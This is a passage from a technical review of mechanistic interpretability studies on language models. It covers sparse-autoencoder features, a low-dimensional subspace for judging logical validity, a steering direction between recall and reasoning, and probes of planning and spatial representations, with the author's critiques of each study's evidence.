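The researchers measured the effect of removing each feature in up to 64 contexts. They scaled each effect to length 1 and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs. If removing a feature for France lowers only "France" in two contexts and lowers "France" and "French" equally in a third, the three similarities are 1, 0.71 and 0.71. Their average is 0.80, and all three effects lie in a single plane. If removing a copying feature lowers only "apple" in one context, "car" in another and "lamp" in a third, the average is 0. When a feature's effects did not share a single direction, the researchers checked for other simple structure, such as a subspace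 of up to eight dimensions.

They compared two kinds of feature. Fact features help to determine which country the model assigns to a city. Operation features are active in at least 90% of the correct answers on one of four tasks: repeating random words, applying labels that the prompt defines, completing rules about invented categories, and translating words. Translation is a mixed case because it also requires vocabulary. These are the results for features with enough data:

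| SAE and kind of feature | Number | Few dimensions | One direction | Diffuse | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, facts | 7,715 | 14.0% | 0.1% | 24.1% | 61.7% |
| TopK, facts | 1,167 | 36.3% | 1.2% | 23.7% | 37.8% |
| Matryoshka, facts | 1,750 | 30.3% | 0.3% | 25.8% | 43.4% |
| ReLU, operations | 135 | 0.7% | 0% | 21.5% | 77.8% |
| TopK, operations | 50 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 38.0% | 58.0% |
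| Matryoshka, operations | 54 | 1.9% | 3.7% | 48.1% | 46.3% |

Of the 80 operation features whose effects could be classified, 74 were diffuse. But the other 159 operation features showed no clear pattern, and in the ReLU SAE, fact features were diffuse about as often as operation features. Operation features differ more consistently from fact features in that their effects are hardly ever confined to a few dimensions.

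The way the researchers chose the features partly explains this difference. They counted a feature as an operation feature only if it was active whatever the right answer was. If such a feature helps the model copy any word, it has to raise the score of whichever word is being copied, so its effect on the logits can't have a fixed direction.

A diffuse effect also doesn't mean that the operation is spread over many units. Removing a feature always changes the residual stream along that feature's own output direction, and later layers turn that change into varied effects. A feature meaning "copy now" could control copying by itself and still have diffuse effects.

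Hoang and colleagues' other ablations suggest that small sets of features do control some of these operations. Removing nine TopK features together cut accuracy on the labelling task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average. Removing 20 Matryoshka features cut accuracy on the invented rules to 17.9%, compared with 92.1% for the controls. The ReLU sets had less effect, and removing five features for copying only lowered accuracy to 95.7%. Both kinds of experiment are causal, but they cover only one layer of one small model.

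### Two dimensions for judging an argument

Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, searched for a subspace without first dividing the activations into features. They asked models to label short arguments 1 if valid and 2 if invalid. One invalid argument has the form "if the lamp is old, it is green; the lamp is green; therefore the lamp is old."

Let h be the residual stream at one layer, μ its average on unrelated text, and P the projection onto a subspace with k dimensions. The researchers replaced h at every token with

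h′ = μ + P(h − μ)

This keeps what varies inside the subspace and sets everything else to its average. The later layers then run normally. Training adjusted the subspace until the modified model's output probabilities matched the original's as closely as possible, and the researchers repeated the search for different values of k and different layers. To remove the subspace instead, they used

h′ = h − P(h − μ)

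A two-dimensional subspace of the 4,096 dimensions at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B was enough to keep accuracy close to normal, as was a one-dimensional subspace of the 3,840 at layer 21 of Gemma-4-12B. With only these subspaces left, the two models' average accuracy was between 96% and 99% on three sets of new arguments. One set used wordings that the search had not included, and another used made-up words. With the subspaces removed, accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance.

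Other abilities showed the opposite pattern. Removing the subspace hardly affected performance on factual questions, word recall, one-digit multiplication or predicting ordinary text, while keeping only the subspace ruined it. This is strong causal evidence that the subspace matters for these judgements and for little else that the researchers tested.

However, the subspace may hold only the model's answer, not the reasoning that led to it. An answer of valid or invalid can be encoded in one number, however much computation produced it. The intervention also leaves all the earlier layers intact, so the model could have computed its answer before the intervention. A linear classifier could read the answer from Qwen's activations almost perfectly by layer 21, and the two dimensions at layer 22 separate valid arguments from invalid ones. In earlier layers, where the model was presumably still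 computing the answer, the subspace generally had to be larger.

Kean and Boix-Adsera tested a simpler explanation, that the subspace only stores whether to write "1" or "2". That seems to be true in the last layer they examined in Qwen. Removing the subspace there cut accuracy to 0% on factual questions answered with 1 or 2, but had no effect when the answers were A or B. Removing it at layer 22 left accuracy on the 1-or-2 questions largely intact, so the subspace at that layer isn't a general channel for the answer.

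A harder test required up to three steps of deduction about invented categories. Both interventions affected performance, which suggests that the model uses this subspace for longer deductions but also needs information outside it. *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace* (2026) uses whole proofs instead of verdicts. It pairs a proof in ordinary language with the same proof in symbols and averages the model's activations over each proof's tokens, which should make the result less dependent on the final answer.

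### One direction, every unit

A function that occupies one or two dimensions can still involve every unit. The simplest case is a flat drawing with unit A's activation on the horizontal axis and unit B's on the vertical axis. Each argument is a point:

| Argument | Unit A | Unit B | A + B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about trains | 10 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| Invalid, about trains | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
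| Valid, about desks | 2 | 10 | 12 | −8 |
| Invalid, about desks | 0 | 8 | 8 | −8 |

The points form a long, thin rectangle that slopes down from left to right. Arguments about trains and desks differ along its long side, while valid and invalid arguments differ along its short side, which runs diagonally upwards. Validity therefore varies along only one direction, A + B. Neither unit is enough to show validity by itself, since A is 10 or 2 for valid arguments and 8 or 0 for invalid ones.

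Removing the diagonal direction means setting A + B to its average of 10 and keeping A − B the same. Both arguments about trains then move to (9, 1) and both about desks move to (1, 9), which erases the distinction between valid and invalid but preserves the topic. Setting unit A to its average of 5 instead changes the sums to 7, 5, 15 and 13, so the valid argument about trains now looks invalid and the invalid one about desks looks valid. It also shrinks the difference between trains and desks. An experimenter who could only switch off units would conclude that validity and topic are inseparable.

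Conversely, logic could be localised in units but not in a small subspace. This would happen if a thousand neurons processed only logic and their activations varied in a thousand independent ways.

Kean and Boix-Adsera compared their subspace only with two entries of Qwen's residual stream that have exceptionally large values, and found no more overlap than expected by chance. They did not measure how the subspace is distributed across MLP neurons. Comparing it with the output vectors of neurons in earlier layers, weighted by how active they are, would show whether a few neurons write most of the verdict or thousands each contribute a little.

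Their results are compatible with the specialised neuron populations that Han and colleagues found. Han and colleagues found that logic and arithmetic belonged to the same population, yet removing the logic subspace spares multiplication. These findings can both hold if the same neurons contribute to the two tasks along different directions.

### A direction between recall and reasoning

The logic subspace concerns one narrow judgement. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for something much broader, a direction that shifts a model between recalling an answer and working it out. At each layer, they took the residual stream at the last token of each question and calculated

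r = average for reasoning questions − average for memory questions

GPT-4o decided which questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, required reasoning and which required memory. The researchers also counted mathematics problems as reasoning and two sets of mostly factual questions as memory. They then added a multiple of r to every token's activation at one layer, with a positive sign for reasoning questions and a negative sign for memory questions. These are four of the six benchmarks, with accuracy before and after:

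| Base model | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GSM8K (word problems) | MMLU-Pro, memory | PopQA (facts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.2% → 33.5% | 49.0% → 53.1% | 41.1% → 48.3% | 33.4% → 35.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.2% → 44.7% | 61.9% → 63.5% | 37.5% → 50.1% | 29.2% → 30.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.8% → 21.7% | 35.1% → 36.2% | 37.8% → 43.6% | 30.1% → 30.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 11.3% → 16.5% | 11.5% → 12.3% | 19.4% → 25.0% | 19.2% → 20.1% |

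The average gain was almost 8 points on each half of MMLU-Pro, whose questions helped to define the direction, but less than 2 on GSM8K and PopQA. The researchers tuned the strength of the push on separate validation questions. They also had to know the type of question to choose the push's sign, so the results don't show that a constant push would help a model.

Pushing the models both ways along the direction is a more informative test. Pushing towards reasoning raised all four models' accuracy on GSM8K and on versions of its problems with changed numbers and other details. Pushing towards memory lowered accuracy on the changed versions more than on the originals, which the models may have seen in training, but raised accuracy on the memory half of MMLU-Pro. The direction therefore has a causal effect, which differs between reasoning and memory questions.

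It is less clear that the direction represents reasoning in general. GPT-4o was instructed to add 0.5 to a question's reasoning score if it contained numbers and 0.3 for each calculation, and to treat inference in the humanities as recall. Any score above 0.5 counted as reasoning. A sample question about a property owner's liability, which requires applying the law to a situation, got only 0.35. The direction could therefore partly represent an upcoming calculation. In Llama 3 8B, a question's position along the direction correlated at 0.84 with GPT-4o's score, but this doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because the score depends on numbers.

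Hong and colleagues also examined 184 questions that Llama had answered wrongly and that lay on the "wrong" side of the direction. Steering them to the other side raised accuracy from 0% to 21%. Any disturbance would probably produce some of that gain, since every original answer was wrong and a random guess among ten options is right 10% of the time. Steering by the same amount in a random direction would show how much of the gain comes from disturbance alone.

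### Fifty entries or a whole layer

Planning offers a different kind of evidence for a distributed signal. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, analysed models' answers to 1,040 planning problems and found that two abilities explained the results better than one. The first is checking which actions are possible now and what they would change. The second is working out which situations could ever arise. In their statistical model, the chance of a right answer is

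p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the language model's two abilities, and b₁ and b₂ are the problem's difficulty for each. If the two factors are 0.9 and 0.1, the chance is 9%, so strength in one ability doesn't make up for weakness in the other.

The researchers then trained linear probes to predict b₁ and b₂ from Qwen3.5-27B's activations at layer 52, and tested them on kinds of problem not included in the training data. If a few units carried the signal, a probe using only those units might match or outperform one using the whole layer, because it would have less noise to fit. Probes using the 50 most selective units for each difficulty had mean squared errors of 1.53 for b₁ and 4.75 for b₂, compared with 1.25 and 4.18 for probes using the whole layer.

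A baseline that used only the type of problem had an average error of 4.00 across the two difficulties. The whole layer reduced this to 2.72, and the two sets of 50 units reduced it to 3.14. About 1% of the units therefore gave roughly two-thirds of the improvement, which suggests that many units carry overlapping information.

Huang and colleagues call these units neurons, but they are the 5,120 entries of the MLP's output. Arora and colleagues' comparison found that using this kind of unit made circuits look far too large. The signal could therefore be concentrated in a few actual neurons and still look spread out across these output entries.

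The researchers assigned each unit to whichever difficulty it correlated with more strongly. This made overlap between the two lists of 50 units impossible, so its absence is not significant.

The probe analysis is correlational, as the researchers acknowledge, and it concerns how hard a problem is, not what the model plans to do. In their causal experiments, they changed the prompt instead. Giving the model a complete list of reachable facts raised its accuracy on one task from 55.4% to 70.0%. This result supports the distinction between the two abilities, but it doesn't show where in the model either one is located.

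### Sparse features for space

*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that only 3% to 5% of sparse features in Qwen2.5-7B were spatially selective. The paper used three kinds of problem: inferring where one object is relative to another, tracking which way someone is facing after several turns, and calculating a position after a series of movements. The selective features for different kinds of problem overlapped by only 12% to 18%.

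In an SAE with 114,688 features, 3% to 5% is about 3,400 to 5,700 features, so these three apparently specialised populations are larger than the percentages suggest. The researchers trained the SAEs only on their own problems, with 300,000 to 420,000 tokens for each language, or about three or four tokens per feature. Features learned from so little text, all of it so similar, could easily be detectors of words like "left" and "north", the same problem that cue words cause for reasoning features.

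The low overlap is also hard to interpret because the researchers trained separate SAEs for each kind of problem. Some of the apparent separation could come from the SAEs themselves, since even retraining a large SAE can change most of its features.

Selectivity and overlap are correlational evidence, so An and colleagues also removed the top spatial features. They report that this reduced accuracy on calculating positions by 14.5%, while removing non-spatial features had a negligible effect. The model had originally answered 52.5% to 62% of these problems correctly, depending on the language, so its accuracy could fall by that much. They report a larger drop of 29% for facing directions, but the model had scored at most 28% on those four-option questions. Its accuracy could not have fallen by 29 percentage points, and a relative drop of 29% would take it from about chance to slightly below.

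Their clearest causal result comes from an experiment that doesn't depend on sparse features. For problems about positions, they replaced one layer's activations with those from a problem in which one movement was different. The model's answers shifted towards the position in the other problem, most strongly between layers 14 and 18 and hardly at all in the final layers. The middle layers evidently carry information that helps determine the position. But replacing a layer's activations changes all of its units and directions at once, so the experiment can't show whether a few units or thousands encode that position.
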